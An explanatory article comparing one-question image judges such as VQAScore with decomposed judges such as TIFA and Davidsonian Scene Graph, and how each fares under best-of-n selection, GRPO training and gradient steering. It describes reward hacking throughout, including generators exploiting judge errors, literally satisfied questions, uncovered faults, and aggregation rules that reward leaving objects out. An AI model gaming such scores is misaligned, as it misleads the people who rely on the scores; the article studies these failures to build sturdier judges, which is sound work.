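# Judging generated images with one yes/no question or with many: which holds up better under optimisation

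## Image judges, optimisation pressure and three ways a score can mislead

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. An image judge is a second program that scores how well the picture matches the prompt. Most current image judges are vision-language models, which take in both images and text and answer questions about the images. Researchers first built such judges to compare generators, but many now also use them to choose among images or to train the generator. The judge's mistakes matter more in these newer uses, because optimising for a high score also favours images that the judge overrates.

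Judges come in two designs. A single-question judge, such as the widely used VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one yes/no question. A decomposed judge, such as TIFA or Davidsonian Scene Graph, splits the prompt into atoms (single objects, attributes, counts and relations) and asks about each one. It then combines the answers into one score using an aggregation rule, such as an average, a product or a veto.

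### From prompt to picture, and from picture to score

Most generators today start from random noise. A diffusion model, in the account of *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), learns to invert a process that gradually adds noise to an image, so it can begin with static and remove the noise step by step. Many recent generators use a related method, flow matching. In the version that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe, training mixes a real image x₀ with pure noise x₁ in the proportion

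x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

and a neural network learns the velocity, the direction and speed at which the mixture changes as t changes. To make a picture, the generator starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0, with the prompt as a guide at every step. The route is deterministic: the same prompt and the same starting noise give the same picture, and fresh noise gives another. A prompt therefore stands for a large population of possible pictures, some of them faithful to it and some not.

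A vision-language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the question and the tokens so far (*When Images Speak Louder* (2025) sets out the scheme). A judge needs only the first of these steps. The developer shows the model an image, asks a yes/no question, and reads off how probable "yes" and "no" are as the first word of the answer. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, turn the pair into one number:

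score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Some developers ignore the probabilities and score a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The question can also be worded so that "no" is the better answer. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the normalised probability of "no" as the score.

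Such a number describes the model's next word, and describes the image only indirectly. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that vision-language models were not originally trained as classifiers. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten images with that score are right. When Xu and colleagues used a general-purpose model as a judge, they calibrated its acceptance threshold on a separate set of prompts.

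### Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 800 prompts built from templates that combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the counts from two to seven. One prompt, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", has seven atoms: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic and cows.

A single-question judge would ask whether the image shows four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, and score the probability of a yes. The judge that Kamath and colleagues propose, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and records the probability of the expected answer, which for some questions is a word such as "four" or "white". They give the full record for one image by the generator FLUX.1-dev, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge:

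| Question | Expected answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.00000008 |
| What color are the bicycles? | white | 0.99 |
| Are there any bicycles in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.99 |
| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows in the image? | yes | 0.99 |

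The arithmetic mean of the seven numbers is 0.71. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root, is 0.01. The same answers can therefore rate the image as fairly good or as a failure, depending on which mean is used. If the judge has counted correctly, though, none of this is misleading, because the generator did miss both counts and the record shows which atoms went wrong.

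Some decomposed judges make certain questions depend on the answers to others. For example, a yes about the colour of the bicycles counts only if the judge has already found bicycles, since a yes about the colour of an absent object is meaningless.

### Selecting, training and following the gradient

The simplest way to raise a score leaves the generator unchanged. In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n images for the same prompt from different starting noise, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring image. Xu and colleagues study a similar procedure that generates one image at a time, stops at the first that scores at least 0.8, and falls back on the highest-scoring image if the budget runs out. In both cases the judge returns only one number per image, so its weights can stay secret. Nothing the developer learns about one prompt carries over to the next.

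Retrying improves the odds of returning a right image only up to a limit, which depends on the judge. Suppose half of a generator's images for some prompt are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues prove that with unlimited retries, the odds that the returned image is right equal the original odds times the ratio of the two acceptance rates. In this case, the odds are 9 to 1. If the judge accepts 30% of the wrong images instead, they are 3 to 1.

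Keeping the highest-scoring image rather than the first acceptable one also favours images that score well because of the judge's own biases. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports a search of this kind using a model that scores beauty. The beauty score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIPScore, an older measure of how well image and text match, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Scores from two other graders rose slightly, so the damage was small. The paper still warns that random search quickly converges on the bias of whatever model does the scoring.

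Picking the best of even a few images can raise a score considerably. Xu and colleagues tested the generator Z-Image-Turbo on GenEval 2, scoring its images using Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean. Single images scored 30.4 out of 100, and the best of five, as picked by Soft-TIFA, scored 48.7. Because Soft-TIFA both picked and graded the images, we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement a human would notice.

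Reinforcement learning changes the generator. The version that most work on image generators now uses is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Liu and colleagues adapted it to flow matching. For each prompt the generator produces a group of images and the judge scores each finished picture; the intermediate, half-noisy stages receive no score of their own. The training procedure then computes an advantage for every image:

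advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Each update to the generator's weights makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparing images within the group replaces the separate value-estimating network of older methods. A deterministic generator could explore only by varying its starting noise, so Liu and colleagues add randomness to each generation step during training. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the trained generator drifts from the original.

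Four images with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the best image gets an advantage of 1.60. In a group with scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the best image gets an advantage of 1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of one hundredth count for as much as a difference of three tenths, and a hundredth may well be noise in the judge. If all the images in a group have the same score, the generator learns nothing from that group.

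Like best-of-n, GRPO uses only scores, but its gains accumulate in the generator. If one image happens to score well because of a quirk in the judge, the generator can learn to exploit that quirk across thousands of prompts.

A developer who has the judge's weights can also follow its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the score. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* computes this gradient for a yes/no question by working backwards from the log-ratio of p(yes) to p(no), through the judge's layers, to the image. In training, the same calculation continues into the generator and adjusts its weights, as in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

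Selection and GRPO can exploit a weak spot in the judge only after the generator has produced an image that hits it. A gradient can steer the generator towards the weak spot before then. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that this makes gradient methods more prone to exploit a judge's faults, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Hard yes/no answers offer some protection, because a tiny change in the pixels almost never flips a no to a yes, so there is no slope to follow. However, anyone with the judge's weights can get around this by using the token probabilities behind the answers.

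Optimisation pressure is how hard a developer selects or trains. It grows with the number of images in a search and the number of updates in a training run. None of the procedures has access to what the prompt's author had in mind.

### Reward hacking and its three sources

Reward hacking means raising the score used for optimisation while the quality it stands for fails to improve or gets worse. Some definitions, such as that of Ba and colleagues, are narrower and require that humans find the images worse as reward scores rise. In one of their runs, 400 steps of optimisation on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, raised the CLIP score by 7.27% and lowered two scores that predict human preference by 2.78% and 4.38%. Those two scores also come from models, so the run shows that the judges disagree, but not which of them a human would agree with.

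*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A judge reduces everything a person might want from a picture to one number, so many different pictures receive the same score. The optimiser does not distinguish between good and bad pictures with the same score, and it tends to produce the bad ones if they are easier to make. A bad picture can score as well as a good one in three different ways.

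Judge error is the simplest of the three. The question is sound, but the judge misperceives the image and answers wrongly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a vision-language model that decides whether a simulated robot has finished a task such as assembling a nut. The model often reported success too early, so the robot's reward climbed during training even though it never completed the task. In the running example, suppose the image shows five white bicycles in a tangle, with one frame half hidden behind another, and the judge counts only four. Judges can err in either direction, but optimisation favours images that wrongly get a yes, whereas a false no only steers it away from some good images.

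In a literal-satisfaction cheat, the judge correctly answers yes to the question as worded, but the image is not what the prompt's author wanted. For example, Kamath and colleagues told human annotators to accept an object as "above" another if it was higher in space or merely higher in the flat plane of the picture. Someone who asked for a lamp above a table could therefore get a lamp standing on the floor some way behind it, and the judge would still be right to say yes. In the bicycle example, the image could show three plastic cows behind a poster with a photograph of four white bicycles. A fair judge could count those as four bicycles and answer all seven questions as expected. Whether this image is a cheat depends on what the author intended, which the prompt does not record, and if a template assembled the prompt, we have to imagine the author as well.

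A coverage gap is a fault in the image that no question covers. The same annotators' instructions give an example for the prompt "two dogs" in which one dog has two faces. The correct answer to the question about the prompt is yes, because two dogs are identifiable. Only a separate question about quality reveals the fault, and an ordinary image judge does not include one. In the running example, the corresponding image has four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows, all countable and correctly placed, but the front wheels have melted into the frames and there is a line of garbled lettering across the sky.

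If the judge answers a question incorrectly as worded, the fault is judge error. If every answer is correct and one of the questions covers what went wrong, that question was worded too generously. If no question covers it, there is a coverage gap. Some images are borderline, such as a bicycle without handlebars, which is a coverage gap for someone who still calls it a bicycle and a judge error for someone who doesn't. The distinction is still worth keeping because the faults need different fixes. A stronger vision-language model may fix a miscount, but it won't fix the poster, which needs a more exact question, or the melted wheels, which need a new question.

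### What splitting the prompt might change

One view is that splitting the prompt into separate questions closes loopholes, because an image must then meet each requirement separately. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, argue that a single yes/no verdict cannot record which constraints an image misses when prompts are long and detailed. The prompts in their benchmark average about 430 words and 30 questions. Their judge also makes some questions depend on the answers to others. If it finds no bicycles, for example, it scores every question about the bicycles as a no without asking it, so an image cannot gain points for the colour of some other object.

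Kamath and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for their measurements, based on perception. As generators improve, their images look less like those on which older judges do well, and the judges agree less with humans. This shift may affect answers to a question about one atom less than answers to a question about the whole scene, but they expect that a large enough shift could make single-atom questions unreliable too.

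*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) describes a rule-based checker as less open to over-optimisation because its score stays at 1 once an image satisfies every spatial constraint. A checklist with hard yes/no answers also has nothing more to reward once every answer is yes. If the checklist averages token probabilities instead, a score of 0.98 can still rise to 0.99, and GRPO can turn that 0.01 difference into a full-sized advantage.

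The opposing view is that splitting the judgement into many questions gives the optimiser more questions to exploit and still misses faults that no question covers. When the score is an average of the answers, a false yes to any question raises it regardless of the other answers, and the optimiser can start with the question on which the judge is easiest to fool. The questions also come only from the prompt, and people who write prompts seldom mention that they want no extra objects or melted wheels.

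The best evidence that practitioners take this worry seriously comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind *Arena-T2I Hard*. They call their checklist reward presence-oriented because it measures whether the image contains what the prompt requests. To discourage unwanted additions, they had to write a second set of questions. They also use a preference reward, which comes from a model fitted to human choices between images, and they built detectors for its known hacks. They designed these detectors so that a detected hack cancels any positive preference reward, while a clean image gets nothing extra. If the detectors had rewarded clean images, the generator could have learned to satisfy the detectors.

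The two views largely concern different failures, and both could be right. Small questions may well reduce judge error if they really are easier and if the aggregation does not let five correct atoms make up for two false ones. They do little about a coverage gap until someone thinks of the missing question. A defender of the single question might reply that one broad question at least allows the judge to mark an image down for a melted wheel, which a set of seven narrow questions does not allow. There is little evidence so far that judges do this. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artefacts, and scored them with a fine-tuned vision-language judge that assesses how well an image matches the whole prompt. The judge gave both images the same score in 149 pairs.

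## VQAScore: one yes/no question about the whole prompt

VQAScore puts the whole prompt into one yes/no question and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* because the usual measure, CLIPScore, often ignores word order and can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. They also presented it as simpler and more accurate than judges that split the prompt into several questions, and they spend much of the paper arguing against splitting.

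### From prompt to probability

A fixed template turns the prompt into a question:

Does this figure show "{text}"? Please answer yes or no.

In the running example, the words between the quotation marks are "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". A vision-language model receives the image and the question, and the score is

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question(text)).

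Unlike the normalised score in the previous section, VQAScore does not use the probability of "No". An image with 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No" scores 0.60 instead of 0.75. The two scores can rank images differently. A second image with 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No" has a lower VQAScore than the first but a higher normalised score, 0.85. Such reversals are probably rare, because a model asked to answer yes or no should give little probability to other words.

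### What a bare yes throws away

Lin and colleagues tested how useful the probability is on Winoground, a set of 400 items with two images and two captions each. The judge scores all four image-caption pairs and solves an item only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Random scoring would solve 16.7% of the items, and humans solve 85.5%. EqBen is a similar test.

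The experiment used the same vision-language model throughout and varied the questions and the scoring method. The model answered either VQAScore's single question or the linked yes/no questions that Davidsonian Scene Graph, a decomposed judge (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023), derives from the prompt. The score came from either the model's generated answer or the probability of "Yes".

| Questions | Score based on | Winoground, items solved | EqBen, items solved |
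|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian | generated answer | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| Davidsonian | probability of "Yes" | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| One question | generated answer | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| One question | probability of "Yes" | 46.0% | 47.9% |

The judge did worse than chance on Winoground when it asked one question and used only the yes or no answer as the score. This is probably because of ties, since if the model answers yes to both captions for an image, they get the same score and the item fails. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score breaks the tie whenever "Yes" is even slightly more likely for the right caption. It also reduces the effect of a bias towards yes. LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, answered yes to 80% of the Davidsonian questions on Winoground whose correct answer was no. If only the answers count, such a model gives many wrong images full marks, but its probabilities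 may still rank them below the right ones.

Another option is to ask the model for a mark out of 100. In *VQAScore*, a plain-language account of the work, lead author Lin (2024) reports that models often give similar marks, such as 90, to most images whether or not they fit the prompt. Two judges that asked GPT-4-Vision for a mark solved 36.3% and 34.5% of Winoground. VQAScore solved 46.0%, but it used a different model because OpenAI's interface did not reveal the token probabilities it needs. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore solved only 29.8%.

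The probability also depends on how the question and answer are worded, which has nothing to do with the image. Lin and colleagues tried 16 question templates on Winoground. Depending on the template, their own model solved 40.8% to 46.5% of the items and LLaVA-1.5 solved 18.2% to 35.0%. The wording of the answer mattered more. With one template, scoring the probability of "Yes it does" instead of "Yes" cut their model's result from 44.8% to 17.0%.

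### CLIP-FlanT5, a model trained to answer questions

VQAScore works with any vision-language model whose token probabilities are available. Lin and colleagues also trained one specifically for VQAScore, called CLIP-FlanT5, which joins CLIP's image encoder to FlanT5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. A small network between them converts the encoder's output into tokens that FlanT5 can process.

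CLIP-FlanT5 uses FlanT5 because it lets each image or question token draw on the tokens both before and after it. A question that mentions bicycles, for example, can therefore affect how the model encodes the image. This cannot happen in LLaVA-1.5, where the image tokens come first and each token can draw only on earlier ones.

Training had two stages. The first used 558,000 captioned images to train the connecting network. The second also adjusted FlanT5, using 665,000 examples from public question-answering datasets. Neither stage used human ratings of generated images. Most of the improvement came from the second stage. The model solved 11.0% of Winoground when trained on captions alone, and a version with 3 billion parameters solved 34.8% after both stages.

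LLaVA-1.5, which scored 29.8%, is a useful comparison because it was trained with the same recipe. Lin and colleagues credit the two-way encoding for much of the gap, but FlanT5 had also trained on more than 400 language datasets, many of them demanding, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They released the model's weights, so a developer can use its gradient as well as its scores.

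### Agreement with human ratings in 2024

Winoground tests matching, not the grading of generated images. *GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests grading, using 1,600 prompts collected from professional designers. About half involve only objects, attributes, scenes and relations, and the rest add harder requirements such as counting, comparison or negation. Six generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, produced the images, and three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5.

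The main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of image pairs for which the judge and human raters agree on which image fits its prompt better, or agree that the two tie. VQAScore reached 64.1%, compared with 57.1% for PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, 54.6% for Davidsonian Scene Graph and 50.8% for CLIPScore. It is unclear how much of the lead over Davidsonian Scene Graph comes from the vision-language model. According to the paper's text, both judges used CLIP-FlanT5, but a table lists LLaVA-1.5 for the Davidsonian Scene Graph result. VQAScore scored 61.7% with LLaVA-1.5, so if the table is right, the lead with the same model is 7.1 points rather than 9.5.

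Replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, raised VQAScore's accuracy from 63.7% to 69.2% on the basic prompts and from 59.6% to 66.2% on the harder ones.

On older benchmarks with simpler prompts, VQAScore's advantage over decomposition was less consistent. On TIFA160, which has 800 rated images, VQAScore had a pairwise accuracy of 71.2% against 61.4% for Davidsonian Scene Graph when both used CLIP-FlanT5. With InstructBLIP instead, VQAScore still led on pairwise accuracy, but Davidsonian Scene Graph had the higher Pearson correlation with human ratings, 63.4 to 58.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect. On DrawBench, where humans only marked images as matching or not, the two methods were close when both used LLaVA-1.5. VQAScore scored 82.2 and Davidsonian Scene Graph 78.8, where 50 is chance.

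All these results date from 2024 or earlier generators, and GenEval 2 later found weaker agreement on images from newer ones.

### Picking the best of nine

Li and colleagues also tested VQAScore under mild optimisation pressure. They took 800 of their prompts, generated nine images for each with DALL-E 3 and nine with Stable Diffusion XL, and had three annotators rate all 14,400. They then compared how highly the annotators had rated the images that different judges picked.

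| Picked by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.34 | 3.39 |
| VQAScore | 4.16 | 4.25 | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| Human ratings | 4.39 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.95 |

When picking one image from nine, VQAScore achieved about 40% of the improvement that picking by human ratings would have brought, and Davidsonian Scene Graph achieved about 15%. Davidsonian Scene Graph's score here was the share of questions with the right answer, so several of the nine images may often have tied for first place, which would have made it worse at picking the best one. For DALL-E 3, almost all of the difference between the two judges came from the harder prompts. On the basic prompts, their picks from nine images had ratings of 4.62 and 4.61.

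The ratings of VQAScore's picks kept rising as the number of images to choose from increased from three to nine. The ratings of CLIPScore's picks from DALL-E 3 fell from 4.05 to 4.01, which is slightly worse than chance. VQAScore therefore held up better than CLIPScore under a small amount of selection. But choosing among nine images is a light test compared with thousands of training updates, and the annotators rated only how well each image matched the description, so an image with a melted wheel could still get full marks.

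Li and colleagues nevertheless expect Goodhart's law to apply to VQAScore. In images where the score and human ratings disagreed, they found that the judge miscounted large groups, missed small details and misread ambiguous prompts. In one case it accepted two pairs of shoes as "two shoes". A generator optimised harder against the score could learn to produce more images that the judge gets wrong in these ways.

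### One person on the phone, another sitting angrily

Lin and colleagues argue that decomposition fails on complex prompts because the generated questions are often irrelevant or lose the structure of the sentence. Their main example is the Winoground caption "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". They list three questions that Davidsonian Scene Graph, with ChatGPT writing the questions, produced for it:

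- Is the someone happy?
- Is there another person?
- Is there a phone?

The other caption in this Winoground item swaps the emotions, so that the caller is angry and the sitter is happy. An image of that scene also contains a phone, another person and someone happy, so a judge could correctly answer yes to all three questions and give the wrong image full marks. VQAScore's question contains the whole sentence, in which "happily" describes the person on the phone. This gives the model the information it needs to tell the two scenes apart, although it may misread the sentence.

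Lin calls "Is there another person?" irrelevant because it cannot distinguish the two scenes. That seems too harsh, since an image with only one person does not match the prompt. The more serious faults are that no question covers the sitter's anger and that "the someone" could mean either person, so an image could satisfy the question's wording without matching the prompt.

The questions "Is someone talking happily on the phone?" and "Is someone sitting angrily?" would avoid both faults. Both answers are yes for the right image and no for the swapped one. Assuming that nobody is happy and angry at once, two yeses also imply two people. The prompt can therefore be split without losing its meaning, but ChatGPT split it in the wrong places.

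Other examples have similar faults. For a prompt in which all paper aeroplanes but one fly along a curved path, one question was "Is there one paper airplane?" Read strictly, this favours an image with a single aeroplane over one that follows the prompt. Another prompt describes a boy in a red jumper who is taller than a boy in a white T-shirt. The questions Li and colleagues list include one about whether the boy in the red jumper is wearing a red jumper, but none about which boy is taller. A more capable language model, or a person checking the questions, could correct these mistakes.

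### What splitting itself loses

Some prompts are harder to split, however good the question writer is. The phone prompt divides neatly because its two halves describe different people. In the running example, the relation "in front of" connects the bicycles to the cows, so any split has to mention at least one group twice. Suppose a judge asks three questions:

- Are there four white bicycles?
- Are there three plastic cows?
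- Are the bicycles in front of the cows?

An image could show four white bicycles behind three plastic cows, with two red bicycles in front. The answers to the first two questions are yes, and the red bicycles could make the third answer yes too. The prompt requires the same four bicycles to be white and in front of the cows, but separate questions allow different bicycles to meet different requirements.

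The obvious fix is to ask whether the four white bicycles are in front of the three plastic cows, but that question is almost the whole prompt again. A decomposed judge can include it alongside the shorter ones, but answering it takes the same ability to understand a complex scene that VQAScore relies on. Splitting a prompt into shorter questions makes each one easier to answer but can lose track of which object is which.

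The Winoground experiment gives a rough idea of how much the questions matter. VQAScore solved 46.0% of the items and the standard Davidsonian judge solved 9.8%, both using CLIP-FlanT5. Scoring the Davidsonian questions by probability raised the judge's result to 28.3%, so about half of the gap came from the scoring method. The remaining 17.7 points came from the questions and the way the judge combined their answers. The experiment can't show how much of that remaining gap a better question writer would recover.

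A more recent result suggests that the model that writes the questions matters a great deal. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with 9 billion parameters to split prompts into linked questions. A second model of the same size answers each question, and the judge uses the normalised probability of "Yes", much as VQAScore does. If a basic requirement, such as the presence of an apple, scores poorly, the judge also lowers the score for the apple's colour.

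Liang and colleagues tested their decomposed judge on SVG images, which describe pictures as shapes instead of pixels. The judge agreed with human annotators about which image was more faithful in 88.0% of 1,327 pairs. It was more accurate than nine other judges, including a vision-language judge from the same model family with 122 billion parameters. So a well-built decomposed judge can beat a much larger model, at least on simple graphics. The result calls for some caution because Liang and colleagues designed both the judge and the benchmark. After running all the judges, they also reviewed pairs where several judges disagreed with the human label, corrected 12 labels and removed 25 pairs.

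### What one probability hides

Even when VQAScore ranks images correctly, it does not show which requirement an image failed. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about human ratings of whole prompts: an image of "six oval stones" may score poorly because there are too few stones or because they are not oval. A VQAScore of 0.45 for the running example is just as ambiguous, because it combines how well the image fits the prompt with the model's uncertainty. There may be five bicycles, the cows may look wooden, or the image may be correct but with one bicycle that is hard to see.

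VQAScore also has an aggregation rule of sorts, but it is implicit in the model's weights. The FLUX.1-dev image in the previous section met five requirements and missed both counts. A model that treated the prompt as a strict list of conditions would give that image a VQAScore near zero, because one clear failure makes the correct answer "no". But the formula doesn't require this, and a model that responds mainly to the presence of white bicycles and plastic cows could give the image a high score.

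VQAScore often seems lenient. Hayes and colleagues observe that its scores are generally high and that it has difficulty identifying tasks on which generators usually fail. On the basic prompts of GenAI-Bench, images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average VQAScore of 0.75, while their average human rating of 3.2 was close to the level for "several minor discrepancies". These averages could come from a mixture of perfect images and complete failures, so they do not prove that individual near misses score well.

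If they do, an optimiser can trade one requirement against another. Suppose an image with the correct four bicycles scores 0.80 because one frame is partly hidden, and an image with five clearly visible bicycles scores 0.84. Best-of-n selection would return the image with five, and GRPO would make images like it more likely. This can happen even if the judge detects the extra bicycle, as long as clear colours and a tidy arrangement raise the probability of "Yes" by more than the extra bicycle lowers it.

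A decomposed judge that averages its answers allows the same trade, but its separate scores make the trade visible, and the developer can multiply the scores instead or reject any image with the wrong count. With VQAScore, the developer can change the template, raise the acceptance threshold or use a different model, but cannot set how much a wrong count lowers the score.

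## TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph: one question per requirement

Many decomposed judges build on two from 2023, TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph. In both, a language model writes questions from the prompt alone, and a vision-language model then answers them for each image. TIFA agreed with human ratings much better than CLIPScore did. Davidsonian Scene Graph uses the same method, but each question checks a single requirement, no two check the same one, and some count only if the answer to another is yes.

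### How TIFA turns a prompt into a score

In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote 15 examples by hand for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. Given a new prompt, GPT-3 lists its elements, sorts them into 12 categories such as animal, colour and counting, and writes two questions about each element. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", it writes "Are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "How many dogs are there?" (1, 2, 3 or 4).

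A second language model, UnifiedQA, then filters out bad questions. It answers each question twice from the prompt, with no image, once by choosing from the answer options and once in free text. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA picks the same option as GPT-3 and its free-text answer closely matches the wording of GPT-3's answer (a word-level F1 above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). People who checked 1,000 questions that passed the filter found problems with only seven.

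Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining questions about the image. Hu and colleagues recommend mPLUG-large, which writes a free answer that TIFA matches to the closest option. The score is the share of correct answers:

faithfulness(T, I) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[answerᵢ = expected answerᵢ]

Here T is the prompt, I is the image and N is the number of questions. The term after the sum sign is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, so an image with five right answers out of six scores 0.83.

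The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about two thirds of them yes/no. Annotators rated 800 images on a scale from 1 to 5, one from each of five generators for 160 of the prompts. Hu and colleagues compared these ratings with TIFA and CLIPScore scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the images in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. TIFA's correlation was 0.60 when mPLUG-large answered the questions and 0.49 with the weakest of the five answering models, while CLIPScore's was 0.33.

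Annotators also answered 1,029 of the questions, and mPLUG-large agreed with them 84.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues then checked the model answers that had lost an image a point, and the human answers supported the deduction in more than three quarters of cases. This is reassuring about undeserved deductions, but the check leaves out undeserved points, which are the errors that optimisation selects for. Scoring an image took 1.6 seconds, which Hu and colleagues thought fast enough for optimisation, whether by picking among images or by reinforcement learning.

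### Atoms, duplicates and dependencies

For the prompt "A chair in the corner on a boat", TIFA's questions included both "is there a chair in the corner?" and "is the chair in the corner?", as well as both "is this a boat?" and "what type of vehicle is this?". Each pair tests one requirement twice, giving it double weight in the average. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* reports that experts who assessed questions for 30 prompts judged 65.4% of TIFA's to be unique and 78.5% to be atomic, compared with 97.5% and 96.5% of Davidsonian Scene Graph's.

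Davidsonian Scene Graph is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence into simple propositions. It defines an atomic proposition as a statement that can be checked against the image and cannot be split into smaller checkable statements. Such a proposition may concern an object, an attribute, a relation or something global such as the lighting. The question "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is not atomic, because a no could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is another colour.

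A language model, PaLM 2 in the main experiments, builds the questions in three steps. It first lists the atoms in a compact notation that pairs each attribute with its object and each relation with its two objects. It then turns each atom into a yes/no question. Finally, it records which atoms depend on which others, forming a directed graph with arrows from each parent question to its children.

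Davidsonian Scene Graph connects its questions with arrows because vision-language models give contradictory answers. For an image meant to show a car playing soccer, the model answered no to "Is there a car?" and yes to "Is the car playing soccer?". For another image, the answers were no to "Is there a man?" and yes to "Is the man surfing?". In the graph, "Is there a car?" is the parent of "Is the car playing soccer?", and a no to the parent overrules a yes to the child.

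### The bicycles and cows as a graph

In Davidsonian form, the seven atoms of the running example become these yes/no questions:

| Atom | Question | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| bicycles | Are there bicycles? | none |
| four | Are there four bicycles? | bicycles |
| white | Are the bicycles white? | bicycles |
| cows | Are there cows? | none |
| three | Are there three cows? | cows |
| plastic | Are the cows plastic? | cows |
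| in front of | Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | bicycles, cows |

Suppose an image shows three plastic cows with four white garden chairs in front of them, and no bicycles. The answering model correctly says there are no bicycles, but because of the chairs it mistakenly answers yes to the other three questions about bicycles. Without dependencies, the image gets six yeses out of seven, a score of 0.86. With dependencies, the no to "Are there bicycles?" means the other three bicycle questions also count as no, and the score falls to 3/7, or 0.43.

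There is also a second way to use the dependencies, which is to drop the children from the calculation. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* tests both and uses the first in its main results. *CRAFT* (2025), however, gives the second as the formula for the Davidsonian score:

score = yeses among valid questions / number of valid questions,

where a question is valid if its parents hold. In the garden-chair image, only four questions are valid, and three have a yes, so the score is 0.75. The choice of rule can change which image wins:

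| Image | No dependencies | Children become no | Children dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| White chairs instead of bicycles | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Bicycles and cows, both counts wrong | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Bicycles wrong in number, colour and position | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

If the judge drops child questions when the answer to their parent question is no, a generator that struggles with bicycles can raise its score from 0.57 to 0.75 by leaving the bicycles out. If the judge counts those child questions as no, leaving out an object can never raise the score on the questions about it. Anyone optimising against such a judge should therefore check which rule the code applies.

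The rule makes less difference in ordinary evaluation. With the vision-language model PaLI answering, the judge agreed with human answers on 65.2% of questions when dependencies were ignored, 71.4% when child questions were dropped and 73.8% when they were counted as noes. The correlation with overall human ratings barely changed (0.570, 0.561 and 0.571 respectively). *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026) drops the child questions in its official scores, and counting them as failures instead changed only two positions in its ranking of generators. But none of these images had been selected to exploit the rule, whereas an optimiser would favour images on which the rules disagree.

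The same work found that directly linked requirements succeed and fail together more often than they would if they were independent, so seven questions provide fewer than seven independent checks.

### Cheats that the questions catch

The graph helps most clearly when an object is missing, provided the judge answers the parent question correctly. If the judge mistakes four white scooters for bicycles, the graph doesn't help, because the false yes to the parent question lets the answers to all three child questions count.

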